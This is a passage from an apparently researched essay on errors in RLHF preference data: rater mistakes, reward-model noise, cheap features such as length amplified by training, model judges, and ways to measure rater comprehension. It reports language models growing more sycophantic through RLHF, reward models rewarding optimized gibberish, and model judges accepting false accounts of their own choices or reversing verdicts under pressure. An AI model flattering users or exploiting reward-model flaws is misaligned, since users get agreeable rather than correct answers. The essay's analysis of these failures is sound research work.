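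Suppose that answer A is correct, answer B reads better, and only 40% of raters check the content. Those raters pick A and the other 60% pick B, so a majority of 101 raters will pick B about 98% of the time. The reward model learns to score A about 0.4 points below B, and additional ratings make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

The usual accuracy check doesn't catch the problem, because it compares the reward model with held-out ratings from the same kind of raters. On pairs like this one, a reward model that ranks A first matches 40% of the ratings, while one that ranks B first matches 60%, so the worse reward model scores higher. A more elaborate statistical model might reveal two groups of raters, but the ratings alone would not show which group had checked the content.

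It is hard to say how many ratings in real datasets are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39% of the samples in Bai and colleagues' dataset as noisy, and notes that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Wu puts the noise in the same dataset at 10–15%, because raters and Anthropic's researchers agreed on about 63% of pairs. That seems too low, because if both groups err independently at a rate ε, they agree on (1 − ε)² + ε² of pairs, and 63% agreement implies that ε is about 25%. If the researchers were always right, the raters' error rate would be 37%. All these calculations count differences in taste as errors, and none distinguishes random from systematic error.

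### Why training favours cheap features

A reward model trained on ratings based on surface impressions will usually give some weight to content and some to polish. Which of them improves during RLHF depends on those weights and on how easily the language model can change the content and polish of its outputs.

The objective in the last stage of RLHF, which is reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, has a known best solution:

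π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

In words, the best model multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that a share q of the starting model's responses have some feature, and that these responses score g points higher on average than the rest. If β is large, so that training changes the model only a little, the share of responses with the feature rises by about

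q(1 − q) × g / β

For example, half of a model's responses to a difficult maths problem might have headings, which add 0.5 points to the reward, while only 2% contain a correct solution, which adds 2 points. Although a correct solution adds four times as much reward, with β = 4 the share of responses with headings rises by about 3 percentage points and the share with a correct solution by about 1, because headings are much more common in the starting model's responses.

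Stronger training can change this. If the two features are independent and β is 0.5, headings appear in 73% of responses and correct solutions in 53%. The gap narrows because the larger reward for a correct solution now has a much greater effect. This works only if the model sometimes finds the solution, which the missing text made unlikely in Wen and colleagues' passage experiment.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), by Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia, uses similar reasoning to explain why models become more inclined to agree with their users. According to a summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the direction of the change depends on the covariance between agreement and learned reward among the starting model's responses. If each response either agrees or doesn't, that covariance is q(1 − q)g, where q is the share of responses that agree and g is how much higher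 their average learned reward is than that of the other responses. So even a small bias among raters can have a visible effect if the starting model already agrees with users fairly often.

Length is the best-known feature that is easy to produce, since almost any model can write more. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues in which length accounted for much of the measured gain from training on preferences. The 2026 paper adds that developers usually find and correct such features one at a time. Once developers remove the reward for length, training will favour the next easiest feature that the reward model still overvalues.

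### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Wu ran a choice-blindness experiment with raters and also tested how wrong ratings affect reward models. The second experiment used 160,800 training pairs from Bai and colleagues' dataset. Wu swapped the labels in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs, so that the rejected response counted as the chosen one. Wu then trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

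The main measure was the margin, which is the average difference in score between the chosen and rejected responses. For the smaller model, the margin halved when Wu had swapped 16.3% of the labels. For the larger one, this took 32.6%. Accuracy fell much more slowly. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Labels swapped | Loss of accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently than without swaps |
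|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

A smaller margin is not necessarily damage, so Wu's conclusion that standard accuracy hides most of the damage is only partly true. By the formula for random error, swapping a share ε of the labels should multiply the margin on close pairs by 1 − 2ε, which is one half when ε is 25%. The two measured values fall on either side of one half. The order of the responses should stay the same, so there is little for accuracy to detect. Halving every reward also affects training the same way as doubling β, which developers can adjust.

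Changes in how the model ranks pairs matter more than the fall in accuracy. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss nearly all of these changes. Many probably involve close pairs, and retraining the model from a different random start might also reorder some pairs. Wu found that statistical tests can detect even 10% corruption, but the tests need several trained models or a set of labels known to be clean.

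*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. It replaced labels with random ones and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test with a better and a worse response for each prompt. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels randomized, 72.2% with three-quarters, and 53.2% with all of them. The shares of labels randomized sound more extreme than Wu's percentages because a random choice between two options is right about half the time, so randomizing 50% of the labels reverses only about 25% of them.

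The average also hides a difference between easy and hard prompts. When the share of randomized labels rose from a quarter to three-quarters, accuracy on hard chat prompts fell from 67.8% to 54.8%. Accuracy on ordinary chat prompts was still 87.2% with three-quarters of the labels randomized. Random errors may therefore do the most harm on hard prompts, where careful ratings are most needed.

Wu also compared two ways of choosing which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping the clearest pairs left the margin largely intact, while swapping the closest ones nearly eliminated it. If this holds up, it is a problem for RLHF, because raters are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs. But the result is surprising, because in the standard training formula a wrong label on a clear pair changes the scores more than one on a close pair, so one would expect it to do more harm. The experiment is worth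 repeating with a different way of deciding which pairs are close.

Wu tested whether the damage affects which responses get picked by having a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked its highest-scoring response from a sample of up to 64, and the reward model trained on the original labels then scored that pick. Choosing from the largest sample raised this score by 0.335 when no labels were swapped and by almost nothing when half were swapped.

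However, the reward models' scores for their choices kept rising as the sample grew, even for the model trained on 50% swapped labels. Wu calls this an illusion of optimization. Any scoring rule would produce this rise, since the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of any 32 of them. The result is still a useful warning for developers who treat a rising reward as evidence that their model is improving.

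None of the swaps depended on how the responses looked, so the experiment shows little about raters who choose by surface features. The judge in the last test had learned from the same raters' labels, so it would share any systematic error they had made. A more relevant experiment would start with pairs whose better response is known, and swap labels only where the worse response is longer or better formatted. Researchers could then use correct answers to compare the damage with that from an equal number of random swaps.

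### Removing the question and rewording the answers

Another way to examine a reward model is to change its input and see whether the score changes as it should. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this with reward models for mathematics, which estimate the probability that a solution is correct. These models learned from solutions labeled correct or incorrect rather than from preference ratings.

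The researchers measured how much the score moved after each change. Removing the question changed the score least, pairing the solution with a different question changed it more, and replacing the question's numbers with random ones changed it most, especially on school word problems. Cutting parts of the solution also changed the score considerably. Removing the second half of the steps often had a larger effect than removing the first half, and leaving only the final answer had the largest effect of the cuts.

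Xu and colleagues then used the reward models to choose among several solutions to the same problem. In one test, a small Llama model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a larger reward model picked one. The results are averages over four sets of problems:

| Input to the reward model | Correct solutions |
|---|---|
| No reward model, one solution per problem | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 35.2% |
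| Full solution without the question | 32.2% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6% |
| Full solution with the wrong question | 24.0% |

The evidence supports only part of their conclusion that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is consistent and complete, and that understanding the question matters less than people assume. Without the question, the reward model lost 3.0 of the 10.4 points it had gained, which is more than a minor loss. It probably kept the rest because solutions usually repeat the important facts of the problem. With the wrong question, it lost the entire gain, so it must have used the question when it had one. A large reaction to changed numbers is also desirable, since the old solution no longer answers the new question.

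The results for a stronger solver are more worrying. When a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model chose among 16 solutions from a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, its choices were correct 66.5% of the time with the right question, 66.1% without a question and 65.4% with the wrong one. The question hardly seems to have mattered. But a single solution was already correct 64.4% of the time, so the reward model added little even with the right question, and differences of a point could easily be due to chance.

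If the meaning of two responses determines their scores, rewording them shouldn't change which one scores higher. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested this with four reward models, using only pairs the models had first ranked correctly. Rewording reversed the ranking in 31% to 53% of pairs from the Anthropic dataset, depending on the model. The range was 28% to 64% for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether answers are true.

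The researchers kept searching for new wordings until the ranking flipped or they reached a limit, so these rates don't apply to ordinary rewording. Some of the new wordings also changed the tone. In one example, "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down" became "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding", and a rater might well like the advice less in that tone. But RLHF also explores many wordings and keeps those with high scores, so weaknesses in the reward model that rarely matter for an ordinary response can matter a great deal during training.

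The reward models also did badly on TruthfulQA before anyone had reworded the answers. Three of the four, including two of the best on RewardBench, preferred the reference answer in fewer than 30% of pairs. An automatic similarity score determined which of the other answers were labelled false, so some may have been true answers in different words. But if most of the labels were right, these three models usually favoured the false answer.

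*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models can score optimized gibberish higher than good reference answers, although they give random tokens low scores.

### Which faults come from the raters

Raters would not choose gibberish over a good answer, so when a reward model scores gibberish higher, the fault must come from the model. Most cases are less clear, because raters also like long and well-formatted responses. Finding out how much of a reward model's length bias comes from its raters requires comparing its bias with theirs.

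In *WorldPM* (2025), raters' choices correlated positively with response length and formatting, and reward models' predictions correlated with them even more strongly. The gap between the two shrank with more training data and larger models. More data also improved the models' accuracy on pairs where raters had chosen the shorter response, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed about the same. The simplest explanation is that reward models learn to use length early and learn more slowly to recognize when a shorter response is better.

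The comparison exaggerates how much the models distort what raters want. Suppose a reward model can detect only length, and raters pick the longer response 60% of the time. The model is most accurate if it always predicts the longer response. Its predictions then have a correlation of 1 with length, while the raters' choices have a correlation of only 0.2, even though the model has learned exactly how often raters pick the longer response. But developers who select the highest-scoring response will also get the longest one every time, so raters who slightly prefer long responses can produce a language model that nearly always writes them.

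*WorldPM*'s result could arise in this way, but the same explanation doesn't fit some results in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). This study tested reward models and model judges on five features: length, structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. The models chose the structured response 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1%. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority of human raters in more than half of the cases. A model that merely exaggerated what raters liked would usually agree with the majority. The study attributes such biases to small regularities in the training data, which reward models then magnify.

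A reward model can also inherit faults from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models trained on identical data but built on different language models, from the Llama and Gemma families. The reward models favoured systematically different values, and the researchers traced the differences to the original language models. Since the ratings were the same, raters can't have caused these differences.

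*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) reached a different conclusion about another kind of bias, where adding a short prefix to the input changes which response the model favours. The language models had different patterns of bias before preference training and much more similar ones afterwards, so the training must have introduced most of the bias. The two findings are compatible, because preference data may override a language model's existing tendencies where the data contain a strong pattern and leave them unchanged elsewhere.

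Wu's reward models also show a bias that can't come from raters. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with no labels swapped to 0.29 with 30% swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels contained no information about which responses raters liked, yet longer responses still tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Wu compares this figure directly with the 0.16, but they are different measures, and the correlation at 50% was 0.15 on the original measure. On either measure, some of the association with length must come from the language model or the training process.

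*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* points out that models of the GPT-4 class produced the labels in UltraFeedback and Tülu 3, two public preference datasets, while human raters produced those in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Programming errors can also corrupt the labels. UltraFeedback contained a scoring bug that someone discovered only by inspecting the data months after its release. According to Wu, correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

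Researchers could measure what raters contribute by having two groups rate the same pairs, one with enough time to check the content and one in a hurry. They would then train a reward model on each set of ratings, starting from the same language model. Both reward models would share the faults of that language model, so any consistent difference between them would have to come from the ratings.

### Whether model judges are better

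Many developers now use a language model as a judge instead of a human rater. A model judge doesn't get bored, and running it several times on the same pair is inexpensive. But repeated runs reduce only its random errors. If one judge labels every pair, any bias it has toward polished but wrong responses will appear throughout the dataset.

de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, tested whether models can recognize incoherent stories. They used 25 pairs, 18 of them from research on human reading. In the title example, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years, and later in the story she orders a cheeseburger and fries. In the coherent version, she never worries about her diet. The rest of the story is the same.

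Six openly available models rated the coherence of each story from 1 to 7, with 30 variants of the instructions:

| Model | Coherent stories | Incoherent stories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, with reasoning | 6.17 | 5.00 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, 8 billion | 6.17 | 5.97 |
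| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6.63 | 6.61 |

Four of the six models rated the incoherent stories less than one point lower than coherent ones, and the smallest Qwen model barely distinguished the two. Asking the models for a true-or-false judgment of whether a story was coherent did not help. Having them reason before answering did not reliably help either, because they sometimes flagged harmless details. Qwen3, for example, labeled it a bit odd that a character exercised before and after his walks.

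The effect on quality ratings was even smaller. No model's average quality rating was more than 0.4 points lower for the incoherent stories than for the coherent ones. In preference data, judges often give only an overall verdict, so a livelier style could easily outweigh a contradiction that lowers the rating by 0.4 points.

The models' internal activity was more sensitive to the contradictions than their ratings were. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity which version of a story a model was reading. Right after the critical sentence, it was correct 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The models' coherence ratings identified the correct version only 52% to 77% of the time. The contradiction seems to register in a model's internal activity but have little influence on its rating.

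A further test casts doubt on that interpretation. The researchers added a third version in which a friend has mistaken Mary for someone who is a vegetarian, so the cheeseburger is still unexpected but no longer contradicts anything. The classifier could barely distinguish this version from the incoherent one, with accuracies between 41% and 64%. The activity may therefore reflect surprise at the cheeseburger rather than recognition that the story contradicts itself.

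The study measured people's reading times rather than their ratings of the stories, so it doesn't show that model judges are worse than human raters. The larger Llama model also did far better than the smaller one, and all six models tested are well behind the best current models. The results are a reason to test a model judge, especially a small one, on planted contradictions before trusting it.

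Wu tested whether language models acting as judges would accept a false account of their own choices. Fifteen models compared 200 pairs of responses, and a follow-up message then calmly stated that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine of the models accepted this in no more than 1.5% of cases, while the other six did so in 4% to 33%. Human raters had objected to only 9% of switches, but the comparison is unfair to them because the models still had their original answers in their context. When Wu removed the models' earlier reasoning and left only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

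The judges were much easier to sway when the follow-up message disagreed with them. When it correctly stated their choice but said the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median model changed its verdict 91.4% of the time. This wouldn't affect a developer who asks for one verdict and records it, but a judge might still favour whichever response agreed with the user if the conversation it was rating included the user's opinion.

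## How to measure whether a rater understood a response

It is better to ask raters a question they can answer only if they understood the response than to ask them whether they understood it. People who miss a contradiction in a text may still feel sure they understood it, as many students did in research by Glenberg and colleagues.

### Writing comprehension questions

The friendlier response about airport buses gives 9:50 and 10:20 as the next two departures and recommends arriving ten minutes early. A researcher could ask: "Going by the times in this response, how long would someone who missed the 9:50 have to wait?" The options might be:

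| Option | Kind of answer |
|---|---|
| Half an hour | Correct |
| 40 minutes | Misunderstands the relevant part, by repeating the stated interval instead of comparing the times |
| Ten minutes | Comes from another part of the response |
| An hour | Sounds plausible but has no basis in the response |

*STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020) sets out these four kinds of answer as part of a method for writing reading questions. They are ordered by how much of the text the reader has understood, so even a wrong answer gives some information about comprehension. The correct answer should usually be worded differently from the text, because otherwise people can find it by matching words. The options should also be similar in length and wording so that none stands out.

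"Half an hour" is correct because it follows from the times in the response, even though the buses leave every 40 minutes. Asking what a response says, rather than what is true, keeps comprehension separate from knowledge. But the two can still mix, as in a question by Berzak and colleagues that asks for the purpose of the 1961 Convention on Drugs, which is to regulate international drugs policy. A well-informed person could answer without reading the passage, and others could guess from the treaty's name.

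To measure how much guessing and prior knowledge help, researchers can give the questions to people who haven't seen the text. Berzak and colleagues did this with a language model, which got 37.2% of their questions right without the passages. It got 47.1% right on RACE, an older and widely used set of questions. Random guessing would give 25% in both cases. They also found that people guess very differently from models, so a quiz for raters needs human guessers, who should see the prompt but neither response. If raters who don't know an answer guess as well as this group does, then

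share of answers known = (raters' score − guessers' score) / (1 − guessers' score)

If raters score 70% and guessers 37%, raters knew the answer to about 52% of the questions.

The questions also have to cover the end of the response, since raters skip more words there. Three well-placed questions can cover most of a typical response. *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (Agrawal and Carpuat, 2023) used paragraphs that averaged 137 words, about as long as the responses in PreferRead. For 70% of the paragraphs, answering three questions required at least 60% of the text. A quiz on a pair of responses would therefore need about six questions, three per response.

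Six questions are too few to show whether a particular rater understood a particular pair. If a rater would answer 70% of such questions correctly in the long run, a score based on six has a standard error of about 19 percentage points. Over ten pairs, or sixty questions, the standard error falls to about 6 points, which is small enough to identify raters who understand very little.

Researchers have to decide whether raters can see the response during the comprehension quiz. If they can, a question about bus times may lead a rater to compare them for the first time, and the quiz will then measure what the rater can work out. If they can't, a wrong answer may only mean that the rater forgot a detail. For a study of ratings, I would hide the response and ask the questions immediately after the choice, because the quiz should measure what the rater knew when choosing.

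### Whether quiz scores and ratings move together

In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people from Prolific with no medical training both a quiz and rating scales. Each person read six plain-language summaries of medical research reviews, on topics such as depression and diabetes. Experts wrote three of the summaries. For the other three, participants first asked a chatbot at least three questions about the review, and a language model used the conversation to write a personalized summary. After each summary, participants took the quiz and then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including simplicity, coherence and how well it suited their level of knowledge.

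GPT-4o wrote ten questions about each review and was instructed to make none answerable by recalling a single sentence. Medical experts then selected four, focusing on why the researchers did the study and what they found. Each question had three options, any number of which could be correct, and participants ticked all they thought applied. Someone ticking at random would get a whole question right one time in eight.

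Participants averaged 9.03 out of 12 on the quiz with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the personalized ones. They also rated the personalized summaries higher on all nine qualities, by 0.17 to 0.45 points. But people who gave higher ratings did not score higher on the quiz. The correlations were no stronger than 0.08 in either direction, and Chan and colleagues conclude that perceived quality doesn't reflect actual understanding.

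The joint rise in quiz scores and ratings is weak evidence that people rate texts more highly when they understand them. The model that wrote the personalized summaries had the quiz questions in its prompt, with instructions to supply the information needed for every correct answer and to avoid statements that would support a wrong one. The personalized summaries were also shorter, averaging 285 words compared with 398 for the expert ones, and participants always read them after the expert ones. Participants may have scored higher because the model wrote the summaries to cover the quiz, and given higher ratings because they liked a summary that answered their own questions.

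The lack of correlation between people is also weak evidence that ratings don't track comprehension. With 50 participants, a correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.20 to 0.35. Ten participants got full marks on the personalized summaries, so the quiz couldn't distinguish among the best readers. Some people also give high ratings to everything. If a generous rater understands little and a strict one understands a lot, comparing their ratings will obscure any tendency each has to prefer the texts they understand. For preference ratings, the relevant question is whether the same person gives a higher rating to the text they understood better.

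*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that comes closer to testing this. In it, 150 Mechanical Turk workers read summaries of 50 medical abstracts. Each abstract had one summary by a human writer and six by GPT-4, and all seven had the same three quiz questions. After adjusting for each person's overall performance and each abstract's difficulty, the researchers found that a rating one standard deviation higher went with a quiz score 3.7 to 4.8 percentage points higher, depending on which quality was rated.

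The relationship is real but small, since a single question was worth 33 points. It may be even weaker in ordinary rating. Participants in both studies took the quiz before they rated the text, so those who struggled with the questions had a reason to mark it down that RLHF raters don't have.

Guo and colleagues also found that readers rated the human and GPT-4 summaries about equally on almost every quality, but answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human ones. A reward model trained on those ratings would therefore learn almost no difference between the two. Part of the difference in quiz scores may have come from length, because the human summaries were the shortest and readers could look back at them during the quiz, which made the answers easier to find.

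### Telling unclear texts from inattentive readers

A rater may get a question wrong because of a flaw in the response. Agrawal and Carpuat relied on this to evaluate nine computer systems that simplify text. They recruited 112 native English speakers on Prolific and showed them either original news paragraphs or versions simplified by an editor or by one of the systems. They asked the same 180 questions about each version and added a fifth answer option for questions that readers could not answer from the text.

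| Text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 78.3% |
| Simplified by an editor | 77.2% |
| Best system | 76.1% |
| ChatGPT | 74.4% |
| Worst system | 20.5% |

With 180 answers per row, each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, so the first four rows could all have the same true value. The system in the last row is clearly different. It often deleted or made up information, and readers marked about 64% of the questions about its output as unanswerable. But they also marked 12% to 14% of the questions about the human-written texts as unanswerable, even though those texts contained the answers. Those questions required difficult inferences, so "unanswerable" sometimes meant only that the reader couldn't see how to answer.

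To evaluate raters instead of texts, researchers would give different people the same text and compare their answers to questions about it. They would first test the questions on careful readers with plenty of time and drop any that these readers got wrong. Agrawal and Carpuat's study took its questions from a collection by Berzak and colleagues, in which laboratory readers answered 95.3% correctly and Prolific workers 80.7%. Most of the questions were therefore answerable, and the online workers' errors probably had more to do with carelessness or weak reading skills than with flawed questions.

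A program's answers to questions about a response can indicate whether the response contained the necessary information, but they can't show whether a rater understood it. Researchers have used automatic question answering to evaluate translations and summaries. Agrawal and Carpuat found that a question-answering program ranked the simplification systems in roughly the same order as human readers did (a rank correlation of 0.84), but it was poor at distinguishing systems of similar quality.

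High quiz scores don't show that a text is accurate, because people can understand a false summary. Before *Translating Legalese* (2023) tested how summaries of US Supreme Court opinions affected readers, a legal professional read all the generated summaries to make sure they were faithful to the opinions.

### Planted errors and false alarms

A planted error is a fault that researchers write into a response to see whether raters find it. To test comprehension, the error has to be one that raters can find from the text alone. Many of the intruder sentences in Shen and colleagues' study don't meet this requirement, because readers could find them only by checking facts.

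A planted contradiction shouldn't stand out for irrelevant reasons, such as a change in style. To check for this, Shen and colleagues trained a language model to recognize their replacement sentences without the surrounding article. It was right 55.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for always answering that the sentence belonged, so the replacements evidently weren't recognizable on their own. Researchers could run the same check with people by showing them each altered sentence alone.

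Researchers need to test raters on both sound responses and responses with planted errors, because a rater who objects to every response will find every error. The hit rate is the share of faulty responses that the rater flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound responses that the rater flags. A false alarm is the opposite mistake from a false positive in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where raters accepted wrong answers.

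Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, combines the two rates. It assumes that every response gives the rater a weaker or stronger impression that something is wrong. These impressions form one bell curve for sound responses and another, shifted upwards, for faulty ones. The rater flags a response when the impression is stronger than some personal threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

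d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A rater who can't tell faulty responses from sound ones flags both equally often, so d′ is 0.

Suppose that two raters each judge equal numbers of faulty and sound responses:

| | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 90% |
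| False alarm rate | 30% | 60% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.52 | 1.28 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −0.52 | 0.25 |
| d′ | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Verdicts that are correct | 70% | 65% |

The two raters are almost equally good at telling faulty responses from sound ones. The second finds more errors because this person calls responses faulty more readily, so a platform that counted only hits would prefer the second rater. Averaging the two z values and reversing the sign measures this tendency, giving the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is 0 for the first rater and about −0.77 for the second, who objects on a much weaker impression of error. Clearer instructions about what counts as an error might move the second rater's threshold closer to the first's, but they wouldn't necessarily improve d′.

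The results from Shen and colleagues show how much undetectable intruders can distort the measure. On the texts where all five workers agreed, the hit rate was 30% and the false alarm rate 0.8%, which gives a d′ of about 1.9. Counting only the intruders that were visible without fact-checking raises the same workers' hit rate to about 86% and their d′ to about 3.5. Both d′ values overstate how well a single reader would do, but the difference between them comes entirely from which intruders are counted.

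Measuring d′ for one person takes many responses. With 20 faulty and 20 sound responses, the first rater's d′ would have a standard error of about 0.4. If a rater flags none of the sound responses, z for that rate is minus infinity, so the formula gives no finite d′. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of responses, for both the faulty and the sound sets, so that 0 out of 10 becomes 0.5 out of 11, or 4.5%.

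### Why attention checks and minimum reading times test little

Data platforms commonly use simpler checks than these, such as attention checks, which are easy questions meant to catch people who aren't reading at all. Guo and colleagues asked for the main topic of the text. The right answer was usually the text's most common noun, and the wrong ones were unrelated nouns that sounded similar, so a person could pass after glancing at the first line.

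Such checks do catch some people. Guo and colleagues kept only the records where the worker passed the check and was not among the fastest or slowest quarter. This left 459 of 1,346 records, or 34%. The time limits alone would leave about half, so if failing the check was unrelated to speed, about a third of all records failed it. Removing them is sensible, but doing so doesn't show that the other workers understood what they read. The main results were similar in the remaining records and the full set.

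Minimum reading times are even weaker evidence, because a person can wait without reading. Wu and Aji's Mechanical Turk workers had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, and they still penalized major factual errors no more than bad grammar. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 83 words in 20 seconds, but a pair of the longer answers had about 200. A longer minimum wouldn't help with workers like those in Akoury and colleagues' study, who left several tasks open while the time passed.

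An upper limit on time can exclude some of the most careful readers. This probably happened when Guo and colleagues removed the slowest quarter of participants, since people who took longer tended to do better on the quiz. Self-reported knowledge was no substitute for the quiz. Only 21% of people who called themselves experts on a topic answered more than two of the three questions correctly, compared with 53% of those who said they had never encountered it. The researchers had excluded people with medical training, so some of the "experts" may have been clicking carelessly.

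### Comparing the instruments

Some instruments test one step between a response and a rating, while others test only the result:

| Instrument | What it tests | Cost | Effect on the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions | Reading and understanding | High: someone has to write and try out questions for every response | After the first quiz, raters read in order to pass the next one |
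| Planted errors | Understanding, if raters report the errors; weighing too, if they also choose | Moderate: each plant needs an edit and a check by careful readers | Raters who expect errors start searching for them |
| Reading traces | Reading | Low for cursor tracking, high for a laboratory eye tracker | Blurred text slows some raters down and may make them stop early |
| Repeated items | None of the steps directly; whether the choice is stable | Low: the researchers pay for the same choice twice | Raters may remember and repeat their first choice |
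| Reversed choices | None of the steps directly; whether raters remember their choice and can give real reasons for it | Moderate: the method needs deception and an explanation afterwards | Raters who catch one switch watch for others |
| Known answers | The result of all three steps, together with outside knowledge | High if experts have to establish the answers, low if the answers already exist | Small if raters don't know about them; rewards for accuracy encourage more care |

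The costs are my own rough judgments, but the studies' payments give some idea of scale. Guo and colleagues paid $1 for each summary with its quiz, recall test and ratings, and de Langis and colleagues paid 30 cents for each choice with cursor tracking. The quiz questions cost extra, although language models can now draft them cheaply.

Quizzing raters can change how they rate, and this is harder to avoid than the cost. A study of how people normally rate responses is of little use if its participants expect a quiz. One solution is to quiz each rater once, without warning, after their last choice. This requires many people because each takes only one quiz, but their choices before it are as close to normal as the experiment allows.

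### Combining a quiz, a planted contradiction and a choice

Adding a quiz to the planted-contradiction experiment proposed earlier could let researchers measure reading, understanding and weighing for the same choice. They would put the contradiction in the last third of one response in a real pair, keep the length and tone the same, and check that careful readers could find it.

Each rater would then do nine ordinary comparisons, followed by a tenth that looked no different. A random half of the raters would see the original tenth pair, and the other half the altered one. After the tenth choice, the text would disappear and the rater would answer a few comprehension questions, including one about the end of the altered response. That question should not mention the contradiction. Finally, the text would return, and the rater would say whether either response contradicted itself and, if so,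 select the two conflicting sentences.

For raters who saw the altered pair, the patterns would mean different things:

| Question about the ending | Contradiction | Choice | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Not found | Altered response | The rater didn't read the ending, or forgot it at once |
| Right | Not found | Altered response | The rater read the ending but didn't connect the conflicting statements |
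| Right | Found | Altered response | The rater noticed the contradiction too late, or noticed it in time and preferred the response anyway |
| Right | Found | Other response | The rating probably tracked comprehension |
| Right or wrong | Not found | Other response | The rater had another reason for the choice, or sensed a problem without locating it |
| Wrong | Found | Either | The rater probably found the contradiction only when the text returned, or got the question wrong by accident |

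No single rater's pattern would be conclusive, because people guess and sometimes have several reasons for a choice. Researchers would need to compare the results with those from raters who saw the original pair. Any contradictions those raters report are false alarms, so researchers could calculate d′ for the whole group. These raters' choices also show how often the response would have won without the contradiction.

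Suppose, as before, that the original response wins 60% of its comparisons. Of 100 raters who see the altered version, 40 get the question about the ending wrong and don't find the contradiction, 30 get it right but don't find the contradiction, and 30 get it right and find it. If the first 70 still choose the response 60% of the time and the other 30 do so only 10% of the time, it wins

70 × 0.60 + 30 × 0.10 = 45

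comparisons instead of 60. Most of the failures would then be at the reading and understanding steps. Shorter responses or more time might help the 40 who missed the ending, and asking raters to check for contradictions might help the 30 who read it without seeing the conflict. Telling raters to care more about coherence could change the choices of only three people.

If the altered response also won 60 comparisons, the 30 raters who found the contradiction would have chosen it about as often as everyone else. They might not have minded the contradiction, or they might have noticed it only when the researchers asked. To find out which, the researchers could ask another random group to look for contradictions before choosing. If the raters in this group who found the contradiction still chose the altered response 60% of the time, the problem would be how raters weigh the contradiction, and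 reading more carefully would not change their ratings. If they mostly rejected it, the raters in the first group probably hadn't noticed the contradiction before they chose.
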